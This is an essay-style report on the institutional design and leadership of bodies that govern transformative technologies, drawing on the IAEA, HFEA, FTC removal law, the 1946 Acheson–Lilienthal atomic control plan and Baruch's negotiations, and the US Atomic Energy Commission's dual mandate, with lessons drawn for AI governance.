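# Leadership and institutional design of bodies that govern transformative technologies: nuclear energy, biotechnology and AI

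## What is decided when a governing body is founded

Governments often respond to a powerful new technology by creating an organisation to oversee it. The United States set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, a year after the first nuclear weapons. In 1957 states founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civil nuclear power and checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. A British law of 1990 created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license fertility clinics and research on human embryos. Since 2023 several governments have opened offices that test artificial intelligence (AI) models. These bodies differ in their powers, who runs them and how easily a government can abolish them. Much of the difference comes from decisions that a few people made when the bodies were founded.

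Founders make those decisions when existing agencies lack the staff or legal powers for the new technology and nobody yet knows its risks well. Stix (2021) points out in *Foundations for the future*, a study of how to build AI institutions, that experts disagree about where AI is heading, while institutions are hard to change once they exist. When something unexpected happens, governments also tend to use the bodies and legal texts they already have because that is quicker than creating new ones, so a founder's guesses can shape policy on problems the founder never considered.

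The longer a government studies a new industry before regulating it, the less able it may be to act on what it learns. Wallsten (2026), in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, cites a model by Steven Callander in which policymakers race to learn about a new industry while the industry gains the political power to shape its own regulation.

### The founding choices

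A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that a law, treaty or order gives it. The mildest mandates are advisory. From the 1970s, for example, a committee of the US National Institutes of Health advised on experiments that spliced together DNA from different organisms. The UK AI Security Institute goes further and tests AI models, but it cannot forbid a company to release one. Under a licensing mandate, nobody may carry on an activity without the regulator's permission, and a British clinic that creates embryos without an HFEA licence commits a crime. The strongest mandates give the body ownership of the activity. An American plan of 1946 would have handed the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international authority, leaving states with nothing of that kind to license. Even a body that only coordinates the work of others has some power. Stix observes that such a body amplifies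 its members' interests over those of outsiders, and that whoever sets it up gains an advantage by choosing its first directions.

Some founders have given one body a *dual mandate*, both to promote a technology and to regulate its safety. The Atomic Energy Commission had one until Congress split up the commission in 1974. A decent argument for a dual mandate is that in the early years, the people who understand a technology well enough to regulate it are mostly the people building it. But leaders who expect praise for growth will be inclined to see a safety objection as a delay.

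A dual mandate thus makes it easier for a regulator to drift towards serving the industry it is meant to oversee, which is called *regulatory capture*. Separating the two jobs does not prevent capture. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, a history of US federal departments, Carpenter (2001) notes that the 1883 law that introduced merit-based federal hiring left the top posts to the president and Congress, so organised interests could still influence an agency through the choice of its leaders.

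The founders of a governing body decide whether a group or one person takes the final decisions. In a *multi-member commission*, several people decide by vote, usually with terms that end in different years so that no president can replace them all at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, is a standard example. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), the FTC's founding act of 1914 provides for a bipartisan group of five, whom the president appoints for seven years with the Senate's consent. In a *single-headed agency*, such as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, one director decides. A commission is slower and its members can block one another, but one bad appointee cannot control it.

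Long terms protect a commissioner only if the president cannot cut them short. Congress therefore often added *for-cause removal*, a rule that a leader may lose office only for stated reasons (at the FTC, "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office") and not over policy. The Supreme Court accepted this rule in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed both Democratic FTC commissioners for being out of line with the administration's priorities, and on June 29, 2026 the Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three. The ruling explicitly overturned the 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). CBS News' *Supreme Court strikes down limits on removing FTC members, overturning 90-year-old ruling* reports that more than two dozen multi-member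 agencies had such protection. The Court had already struck it down for two agencies led by a single director, in 2020 and 2021. The 2026 ruling leaves little room for such protection. A body that exercises no executive power at all could still have it, and the Court has treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a special case.

The ruling removes much of the benefit of setting up a new American regulator as a commission if it will have power to license or punish. Congress can still require staggered terms and party balance by statute, but the dismissals of 2025 left the FTC with two members, both Republicans. The ruling rests on the US Constitution, so founders of foreign and international bodies can still protect a leader from dismissal.

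Funders also have power over a governing body. An annual state grant keeps legislators in charge, but it also lets a new government cut the body's funding or turn it to other uses. Wallsten gives the example of the US AI Safety Institute, which the government dismantled and repurposed in less than two years. Fees avoid the yearly budget fight but tie a regulator's income to the fortunes of the industry, as with the HFEA, which charges the clinics it licenses. According to Wallsten, bodies funded by industry tend towards consensus. Wallsten proposes an endowment that donors cannot take back, for a research institute of about fourteen scholars costing some $12 million a year. An endowment suits a research institute, but if a body can forbid things, it would remove one of the few means an elected parliament has to control that body.

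International bodies mostly depend on a small number of governments for funding. Biermann, in *Reflections on the Role of International Public Administrations in the Anthropocene*, cites figures showing that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change drew 95 percent of its income from seventeen countries and, until 2017, 39 percent from the United States alone. Governments sometimes make a body weak on purpose. When they created the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) in 1972, they did not want a strong organisation, so they gave it voluntary funding instead of fixed contributions, no operational mandate and no formal right to initiate new international law.

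Founders also decide who sits on the board and where the staff come from. Experts can follow an argument about reactor design, but they also share the habits of their field and know the people in it. Biermann notes that officials of the International Maritime Organization have a strong background in shipping. British law reserves even the chair of the HFEA for a *lay member*, someone on a board or committee who does not work in the field it regulates.

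Founders must also decide whether to put the body inside a ministry or outside it. The UK AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so it can draw on a minister's authority but is exposed if the minister changes their mind. The HFEA is a separate legal body with its own board. Carpenter gives good reason to doubt that being outside a ministry makes a body strong. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to regulate the railways, was the model of an independent expert commission. In 1913 Congress told it to value the railways' assets, which politicians expected to take a decade, but even the crudest estimates did not appear until 1933. In 1920 Congress asked it for a national plan of railway mergers. The commission spent nine years on the plan, and in three of those years it begged Congress to take the task away. Ordinary departments under the president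 did far more of the planning and invention in that period.

### What leaders add

A founding law sets out a body's legal powers, but its first leader still has to hire staff, persuade outsiders to share what they know, choose which disputes to take on early, and decide how far to go along with the politicians who made the appointment. Persuasion matters most when the body has few legal powers. For example, an office that tests AI models but has no right to demand them depends on the developers' goodwill.

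Robert Cox made the boldest claim for leadership. *The Executive Head* (1969) suggests that the quality of leadership by the chief officials of international organisations "may prove to be the most critical single determinant" of how far those organisations grow in scope and authority. The idea came from a contrast, recounted in the reprint by Cox and Sinclair (1996), between Albert Thomas, the first head of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and Sir Eric Drummond, the first Secretary-General of the League of Nations. Thomas was a politician and led the ILO as one. In 1920 he moved it to Geneva while the League was still planning to hold its first assembly in Brussels. The League's officials were furious, but they later moved to Geneva too. Drummond took a much more restrained view of his job.

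The League failed in the late 1930s and the ILO outlived it. Drummond seems to have thought that Thomas could not have saved the League either, though there is no way to find out. Cox reported wider agreement that the ILO would have ended up as a technical information bureau under Drummond's approach.

Later in the essay, Cox named two abilities he looked for in a leader: keeping the upper hand in the organisation's internal politics, and seeing clearly what the current conflicts and alignments among states mean for it. Wouters and Odermatt (2016), who quote this passage in *Individual Leadership in Guiding Change in Global Governance Institutions*, add that both abilities have limits, since member states hold the power to decide and even a head who brings about change works within what they will accept. The essay should also be read with Cox's own career in mind. According to Mikkelsen (2023),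 in *The Role of the Executive Head in Inter-Governmental Organisations*, he was at the ILO from 1948 to 1972, and in a footnote to the essay he half apologises for how much of it concerns that organisation.

Carpenter's evidence is much more extensive, with over fifty thousand pages of primary documents and data on more than seven thousand civil servants, mainly from the American Post Office, Agriculture and Interior departments between 1860 and 1930. Carpenter asks why some of these departments won autonomy, meaning that their officials acted on their own wishes and that politicians and organised interests deferred to them despite preferring something else. Interior looked best placed to do so. It controlled vast public lands and the pensions of Civil War veterans, and a 1902 law gave it more than $100 million to develop dry land in the West, yet it remained weak. The two departments that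 succeeded were Agriculture, which was small and scientific, and the Post Office, which was huge and had hardly any scientists, so neither size nor technical credentials can account for the result.

Carpenter's answer is reputation. Officials first show that they can do something useful that nobody else in government can do. They then build ties with groups that otherwise have little to do with one another, until refusing the agency becomes politically damaging for a politician of any party. Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department, wanted to take over the national forest reserves from the Interior Department, but the Speaker of the House, Joseph Cannon, opposed him. Pinchot publicised his bureau's work heavily and brought together women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Congress transferred the reserves in 1905, and Pinchot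 then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the act had not provided for. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, who ran the Agriculture Department's Chemistry Bureau, won the Pure Food and Drugs Act after a twenty-year campaign supported by more than a hundred organisations. The powers of today's Food and Drug Administration go back to that act.

Neither man headed a department. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012), which draws lessons from Carpenter for environmental agencies, stresses that the innovators were bureau chiefs in the middle of the hierarchy. The person at the top may matter mainly for the people they hire and then leave alone. Autonomy is not always good. It helped the Post Office under Anthony Comstock act as a moral police force that many Americans feared. It also protected the political opponents of President Theodore Roosevelt and his allies in Congress,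 because postal officials refused to turn that force on them.

The nearest thing to a controlled comparison is *Managers of Global Change* (Biermann and Siebenhüner, 2009), which contains nine case studies of international environmental bureaucracies, among them the secretariats of the climate and desertification conventions and the environment department of the World Bank. Most such offices have similar mandates and similar duties to report to member states, yet their influence varied greatly. The study identified three kinds of influence, which Jörgens, Kolleck and Well (2024) list in *Introduction*, a review of the research since then. Cognitive influence changes what governments know and believe, normative influence shapes negotiations and the resulting rules, and executive influence helps countries carry out the rules. An office's influence depended to an important extent on its leaders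 and staff. Bauer, Andresen and Biermann (2012), in *International bureaucracies*, went further, arguing that institutional design explains the differences only to a limited extent, though they conceded that the link between leaders' actions and their effects outside the office remained poorly understood.

That conclusion about design should be treated with caution. If the offices in a sample have similar designs, design cannot explain much of the difference between them, and comparing secretariats is of little use for understanding the difference between an advisory committee and a regulator that can shut a laboratory. The states involved plainly thought design mattered. In the negotiations over UNEP, the United States pressed for a secretariat with wide discretion, which it expected to influence informally, while developing countries wanted governments to keep tight control.

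### How far the evidence goes

These findings rest on a small number of cases, and we cannot observe how the ILO would have developed under a different head. Even within a single case, influence is hard to trace because international officials often hide their preferences or present them as somebody else's, as Jörgens and colleagues point out. A successful intervention may therefore leave no evidence. Hall and Woods, in *Theorizing the role of executive heads in international organizations*, think that leaders make a difference, but they too find it difficult to attribute outcomes to individual leaders. It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to AI, since writers dispute how much even the nuclear cases can teach about it.

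These examples also suffer from survivorship bias. Thomas is famous partly because the ILO survived. Carpenter chose departments that already existed a generation before 1900 and that nobody broke up or merged during the period, which made sense for following them over time but leaves out the failures. Few of the programmes and agencies that the Roosevelt administration created in the 1930s lasted until 1950, and some of their heads may also have hired well, courted allies and chosen their fights cleverly.

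A body that changes its head but keeps its statute offers a better test, because the rules stay fixed even though circumstances change. The 2009 study found the climate secretariat in a "straitjacket", unable to pursue its own agenda under pressure from governments. Fifteen years later, Biermann reported that it had since escaped these constraints. It did so after the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, widely seen as a disaster, and with the permission of governments that had lost their collective leadership. Christiana Figueres took over the secretariat in 2010, at almost the same time as this opening arose, so nobody can say with confidence how much of the change was due to her.

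## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and every plant able to produce the explosive for an atomic bomb. The plan failed within a year. President Truman had given the job of negotiating it to Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies who had not helped write it. Baruch altered the plan before presenting it. Its failure therefore raises the questions of whether the design was sound and whether a different negotiator could have saved the plan.

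In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there was no adequate defence against atomic weapons and that no country could keep a monopoly on them. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which would study how to control the technology, and the General Assembly authorised it in January 1946. This commission was a forum for negotiation between governments, separate from the US Atomic Energy Commission. Officials in Washington expected its members to look to the United States for a plan but did not yet have one.

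### The consultants

Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which gave the detailed work to five consultants, none of them a diplomat. David Lilienthal, who chaired the group, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal body that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, Charles Thomas was a chemist and vice president at Monsanto, and Harry Winne was in charge of engineering policy at General Electric. General Leslie Groves, a member of Acheson's committee, had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He tried to get his own technical advisers appointed instead of the five, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's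 lessons for new technologies such as AI.

The five first met on January 23 and worked almost full time for more than seven weeks. They toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the laboratory at Los Alamos, and Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. Lilienthal wrote in his journal that no fairy tale or horror story of his childhood could compare with the first day's lecture. They had expected only to list options with their strengths and weaknesses, but by mid-March all five supported a single plan. They attributed their agreement to having studied the facts before anyone had a solution to defend. A profile of Lilienthal in American Affairs also credits his skill at smoothing over disagreements between men who were used to being in charge.

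The State Department published the result in late March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It soon became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

### Why inspection would not be enough

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started from, which was to ban atomic weapons, let every country develop atomic energy for peaceful use, and send inspectors to check. Most of the steps toward producing atomic power are also steps toward making a bomb. Under such a treaty, a country could lawfully mine uranium and run a reactor that makes plutonium, and it would break the rules only when it diverted the material. Inspectors would therefore have to judge what the operators intended. Each country would also have reason to fear that its rivals were cheating, which would tempt it to cheat first.

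The consultants thought the human problems were even worse than the technical ones. A single diffusion plant, which separates the explosive form of uranium from the common form, would need an estimated 300 inspectors. The inspectors would have to check people as well as meters and accounts, and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would. They also doubted that capable people would want the job, which they compared to enforcing Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Airlines, by contrast, attracted good young staff because they offered a future in a growing field.

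An inspectorate that did no research would also fall behind the people it was watching. Barnard and colleagues argued that nobody can look intelligently for a factory whose principle of operation they have never heard of. They wanted the authority to design reactors, search for ore and even study atomic explosives, so that its staff would be the first to know about any new route to a bomb. Its engineers would visit national power stations to give technical help and would learn more about them than a policeman could.

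The consultants deliberately argued for a dual mandate, and not only for the early years. Their argument implies that a regulator needs to keep building for as long as the technology keeps changing. They supported their claim about recruitment with little more than the comparison between airlines and Prohibition squads, and they hardly discussed the conflict of interest that a dual mandate creates.

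### Dangerous and safe activities

The plan depended on uranium being the only substance found in nature in any quantity that can sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. Rich deposits of both occur in relatively few places, so a body that controlled the ore would have power over every later stage of production.

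Barnard and colleagues called an activity dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems in making a bomb: obtaining the raw material, turning it into enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and building the weapon. They proposed giving an Atomic Development Authority a monopoly on all such work, including research on explosives. Countries and companies could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science and operate small research reactors. The consultants would also let them run large power reactors on fuel leased from the Authority, though they were less confident about this. The plants that made this fuel would also generate electricity, so about half of the world's atomic power would come from the Authority.

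The consultants classed power reactors as safe largely because of a technique called denaturing. Mixing in another isotope, a different form of the same element, was meant to spoil the fuel for bombs but not for reactors. The consultants admitted that a country could reverse the process with a large effort, and estimated that it might need two or three years to turn the fuel from one reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists and Groves criticised the report for relying on denaturing. The State Department acknowledged the questions in an April press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), and described a conference of Manhattan Project scientists that Groves had called to examine them. Zaidi and Dafoe describe denaturing as a speculative fix that history has not borne out.

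This was a serious flaw, because if denaturing does not work, the Authority has to own the power reactors too or watch them closely, which brings back much of the inspection that the consultants wanted to avoid. The consultants foresaw that discoveries would shift the boundary between safe and dangerous work, and they gave the Authority the job of constantly reviewing it. But they left open which changes the Authority could make alone and which would need the consent of the United Nations or individual states.

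### Ownership as a warning system

Ownership was meant to make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority may mine uranium, anyone else who opens a mine has broken the rules, whatever the stated purpose. The consultants called this a "red light". The same rule would cover enrichment plants and reactors that make plutonium. A secret programme would need so many forbidden steps between mine and bomb that the consultants thought no country could hide them all. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government to admit the Authority's staff.

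The Authority's plants would still have to stand on some country's territory, and that country could seize them. The consultants did not think guards could prevent this, so they proposed spreading plants and stockpiles among countries to maintain a "strategic balance". A government that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions, and other countries could use similar plants within their own borders. Keeping stockpiles small and making plants hard to convert would give those countries more warning. The plan offered protection against a surprise attack, but if it broke down, several countries would start a race to build bombs from similar positions. It would also have put plants capable of making bomb material into countries that had none. The consultants accepted this because they saw no other way for those countries to feel secure while all such plants were in the United States.

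They gave much less attention to who would run the Authority. They wanted staff from many countries and suggested that the UN Security Council might oversee it, roughly as congressional committees oversee American agencies. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, so it was unclear what would happen if one of them broke the rules.

The United States would hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, but the report set no date for it to stop making bombs. Barnard and colleagues argued that the order of these steps would affect whether governments accepted the plan but not whether it would work, and they left the order to the negotiators.

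### Baruch's version

On March 17, the day Acheson's committee forwarded the report to Byrnes, Truman asked Baruch to lead the negotiations, according to *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history. Truman chose him largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, as Zaidi and Dafoe explain, and gave him the power to make policy. Baruch then chose as his advisers friends and associates who knew little about atomic energy.

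The New York Times welcomed Baruch's appointment and praised his "judicial temperament", as the news agency JTA reported in *Appointment of Baruch as U.S. Atomic Energy Representative Hailed by N.Y. Times*. Lilienthal wrote that the news made him "sick". He had wanted somebody young and free of vanity, whom the Russians would not suspect of trying to put them in a difficult position. He had no old feud with Baruch, who was one of the people he had called on for support in 1941 when the interior secretary tried to take control of the Tennessee Valley Authority.

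Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the report. On June 14 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He proposed keeping the Atomic Development Authority but adding "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, possibly including atomic attack, and removing the Security Council veto in atomic matters. He also wanted private industry to do much of the mining and refining that the consultants had reserved for the Authority.

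Acheson thought the fight over the veto was pointless because, if a great power broke the treaty, cooperation in the United Nations would collapse anyway, and the other signatories would be free to act, even to declare war, without the Security Council's permission. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, made the same point publicly in September. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that by then Baruch may have had little room to give way, because he had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital.

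The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan on June 19. It would have banned atomic weapons and required their destruction within three months of the treaty taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would make sure countries complied. Both would answer to the Security Council, where the permanent members would keep their veto, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. This was close to the approach that the consultants had rejected at the outset. Historians believe that the Soviet government proposed the plan mainly for propaganda and did not expect Washington to accept it.

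In December the UN commission approved the American proposal by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In his letter accepting Baruch's resignation, Truman called the vote a tribute to the proposal's fairness. But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which could also veto it in the Security Council. Lilienthal went on to chair the American Atomic Energy Commission. The IAEA, founded in 1957, received far weaker powers than those in the 1946 plan.

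### Did the choice of Baruch matter?

The case against Baruch is reasonable. He spent months on the veto question, which Acheson considered irrelevant, and relied on advisers who did not know the subject. He and his team preferred no agreement to a compromise because they expected the United States to stay ahead in atomic weapons for decades. A negotiator who wanted a deal more would have handled much of this differently.

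It is much less clear that anyone could have got a deal. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe that Stalin fully committed himself to building a bomb after August 1945 and would not allow foreign inspectors into the country. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up a Soviet bomb. That recollection is late and comes from an interested party, but the Soviet programme did continue throughout the talks, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Many American officials were no more willing to give up the American bomb. They wanted it to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe while their own army was shrinking, and Groves usually told people that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to catch up. By the middle of 1946 the administration was negotiating only for propaganda.

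Comparing the two American texts helps to separate these explanations. The change to the veto was Baruch's own, and the Soviet Union strongly opposed it. But in the first detailed attack on the plan in the Soviet press, *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the transition, which the consultants had also allowed. Wallace complained that by beginning with a survey of Soviet resources, Baruch's plan asked the Soviet Union to show its only two cards, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, while the United States kept its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe count the survey among Baruch's changes. But the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and its geologists would have needed access to the countries concerned to do it. Even without Baruch's changes, Stalin would probably have had to admit foreign geologists before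 the United States gave up any bombs.

A more flexible negotiator could have offered an early end to bomb production, which the consultants' plan permitted, but Congress might well have refused. Byrnes had left powerful congressmen out of his atomic diplomacy in late 1945, and they had undermined it. Truman chose Baruch partly to avoid this kind of trouble, so some of the qualities that made Baruch unattractive to Moscow also made him useful at home.

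I think Baruch's appointment therefore made little difference to the outcome, though it did not help. An American Affairs article that praises much of Lilienthal's work also doubts that his version would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and argue that better policymaking would probably not have prevented it. They list counterfactual changes that might have, including Stalin dying in late 1945, military parity between the two powers, and leaders who were much more afraid of an arms race. They caution that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than about American ones.

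### What writers on AI take from it

Zaidi and Dafoe, who do not recommend an Atomic Development Authority for AI, find it remarkable that the plan got as far as it did. They conclude that proposals that would normally look naive can become official policy when a technology is shocking enough and the international order is already in crisis. One case shows that this can happen but not how often, and this one came soon after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities. They also warn that such support can vanish quickly, as Truman's did once he lost faith in Soviet intentions.

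Zaidi and Dafoe's warning about secrecy is better supported, because secrecy harmed many separate decisions. Groves controlled what other officials knew and used this to win arguments about how long the American monopoly would last. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the whole country had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe advise governments to seek a wide range of views and to include technical experts in the main strategic decisions. They also suggest seeking champions for idealistic policies among officials about to leave office, but their evidence is little more than the examples of Byrnes and Henry Stimson, the wartime secretary of war.

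They list several reasons why the case may be a poor guide to AI. Private companies develop most AI, it is already in use throughout the economy, and it is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons. They also think that today's great powers know more about one another and have less directly opposed interests than the United States and the Soviet Union did, which could make agreement easier.

Later writers disagree about how much of the plan to keep. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works and finds that researchers mostly treat the plan's failure as a warning. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear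 weapons, became possible only once the two superpowers could threaten each other. This fits the dispute over stages and suggests that the leading country has to give something up early, when it has the least reason to. Emery-Xu and colleagues want to revive international control on the scale of 1946, though they concede that it has no modern precedent. In *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), Signore Galilei draws a more modest lesson, that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly.

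Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* questions the common belief that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses and AI does not. Governments had to negotiate that line, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where it lay. The trouble over denaturing supports her point.

The "red light" is harder to apply to AI. Several writers whom Hatz reviews compare advanced chips with uranium, as an input that governments could control. But the consultants could treat any unauthorised uranium mine as an alarm because uranium then had few ordinary commercial uses. Companies already use large numbers of AI chips for ordinary business, so owning them proves nothing about intent. A treaty would first have to set a limit, such as the amount of computing power used to train one model, above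 which only an international body could operate. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody exceeded it inside otherwise legal data centres, which is the kind of inspection the consultants thought would fail.

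## US nuclear regulation: the Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

On August 1, 1946, while Baruch was negotiating at the United Nations, Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act*, which moved the bomb programme from the army to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1954 Congress gave the AEC a dual mandate to promote and regulate private nuclear power. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave its safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which still licenses American reactors. Many of the same officials therefore continued to regulate the industry after their agency stopped promoting it.

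### The commission of 1946

The AEC had five commissioners. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for cause, on the same grounds as members of the Federal Trade Commission. A general manager ran the agency from day to day, and it had separate divisions for research, production, engineering and military applications. The head of the military division had to be a serving officer.

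A nine-member General Advisory Committee, whose first chair was Oppenheimer, advised the AEC on science and engineering. A Military Liaison Committee represented the War and Navy Departments, and the act required the commissioners to consult it on military questions. In Congress, a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, oversaw all of the AEC's work and was entitled to full and current information about it.

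Only one of the Atomic Energy Commission's first five members, Robert Bacher, was a scientist. According to American Affairs, chairman David Lilienthal persuaded his colleagues to agree to give no jobs as political favours, keep party politics out, and leave most of the work to private contractors.

### Lilienthal and Strauss

Lilienthal's confirmation took months. Senator Kenneth McKellar of Tennessee, an old enemy from Lilienthal's years at the Tennessee Valley Authority, insinuated that a man with Lilienthal's eastern European background "must be tainted with Communism", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David E. Lilienthal*. Lilienthal responded by defending individual liberty, and the senators on either side of McKellar applauded. The Senate confirmed him in 1947.

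Lilienthal was better at speeches than at administration. In 1948 Donald Carpenter, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, toured the AEC's field offices and concluded that its decentralised structure placed almost impossible demands on the general manager. Oppenheimer agreed. Lilienthal took offence, then partly accepted the criticism, but the problem lasted for the rest of his term. In 1949 a laboratory near Chicago mislaid some fissionable material, and Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement". The hearings that followed lasted three months and filled 1,300 pages. They found nothing of substance, but Hickenlooper's committee wanted the AEC's whole Washington office at almost every session, so the agency's work stopped. Lilienthal knew afterwards that he would not get a second term.

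Lilienthal campaigned for openness about atomic energy, but in December 1948 he asked Truman to suppress an admiral's article that was meant to calm public fear of atomic weapons. The largest decision of his term was whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the General Advisory Committee advised against the programme, and Lilienthal and a majority of the commissioners agreed. Truman ordered it anyway in January 1950, and Lilienthal left office two weeks later.

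In 1953 President Eisenhower made Lewis Strauss chairman of the AEC. Strauss, a financier and one of the original commissioners, had supported the hydrogen bomb. That December the government suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance, citing old left-wing associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board that the AEC had appointed heard the case in April and May 1954. The FBI was tapping Oppenheimer's telephone and sent Strauss reports of his conversations with his lawyers. The lawyers could not see much of the evidence against him. In June the commissioners voted four to one to deny the clearance. The AEC had accused its own former chief adviser, run the hearing and decided the appeal. In 2022 the energy secretary annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

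Strauss is better known for predicting in 1954 that nuclear electricity would be "too cheap to meter". *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) calls this a flight of fancy that neither the AEC nor the industry shared. Walker and Wellock were both historians at the NRC, and they are surprisingly critical of its predecessor. Strauss wanted private companies to build the first power reactors, with help from the AEC's laboratories and free use of government fuel for seven years. The Democrats on the Joint Committee wanted the government to build them because they thought private industry was too slow. Strauss also had a bitter personal feud with the committee's chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson.

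The commission structure did little to restrain Strauss. Like Lilienthal, he had only one vote, but a majority usually sided with him. Henry Smyth, a physicist, cast the only dissenting vote in the Oppenheimer case. Two years later, Thomas Murray was the only dissenter in the AEC's first big dispute about reactor safety.

### A dual mandate in practice

Congress opened atomic energy to private companies in 1954 mainly for prestige. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would build useful power reactors first, and few people thought the country needed the electricity soon. Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the AEC remained in charge of making weapons, but it also had to encourage a commercial industry and protect the public from that industry's hazards.

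The commissioners cared about safety, if only because one bad accident could ruin the industry, but they also had to show Congress that reactors were being built. In 1956 a bill directing the AEC to build six reactors itself narrowly failed, and the threat of another such bill remained. Safety questions required judgement about reactors that did not exist yet. Walker and Wellock write that officials found it easier to assume that the safety problems would be solved than that the reactors would be built.

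In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor, later named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes more fuel than it consumes, and engineers knew much less about it than about ordinary water-cooled reactors. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that there was too little information to say the reactor would be safe at that site. While the application was under review, Strauss told a congressional committee that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The next day Murray disclosed the experts' doubts. The AEC refused to give their report to the governor of Michigan and offered it to the Joint Committee only if it stayed confidential.

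On August 2 the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. They relied on the act's two-step procedure, which required a company to get one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, and they called the permit "conditional" because the safety questions were still open. Harold Vance, who voted with the majority, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting might delay a very important programme. In 1966, after the reactor had begun operating, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though the public was not harmed. The advisers had been unwilling to vouch for the reactor, but the accident does not prove them right, because their concern was a general lack of data.

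Anderson had his staff study whether to separate promotion from regulation. They advised against it because they thought good people would not want purely regulatory jobs. The 1946 consultants had said the same about inspectors. In 1957 Anderson settled for smaller reforms that gave the advisory committee a basis in law, made its reports on licence applications public and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three changes but accepted them because Anderson had attached them to a bill it badly wanted, the Price-Anderson Act. The act provided $500 million in government coverage for each reactor, on top of the up to $60 million available from private insurers.

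For the next few years the AEC had few reactors to regulate. Then utilities ordered 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them several times larger than any in operation. Between 1965 and 1970 the licensing and inspection workload grew by about 600 percent, while the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months, and one utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition.

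The larger reactors also weakened an important safety argument. The AEC had counted on the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. By 1967 its experts accepted that molten fuel from a large reactor might break through. Public safety therefore depended on emergency cooling systems, which flood the fuel with water if a pipe breaks. Engineers had hardly tested these systems. The AEC was building a reactor to test them, but it diverted money from the project to fast breeder reactors over the objections of its own safety staff.

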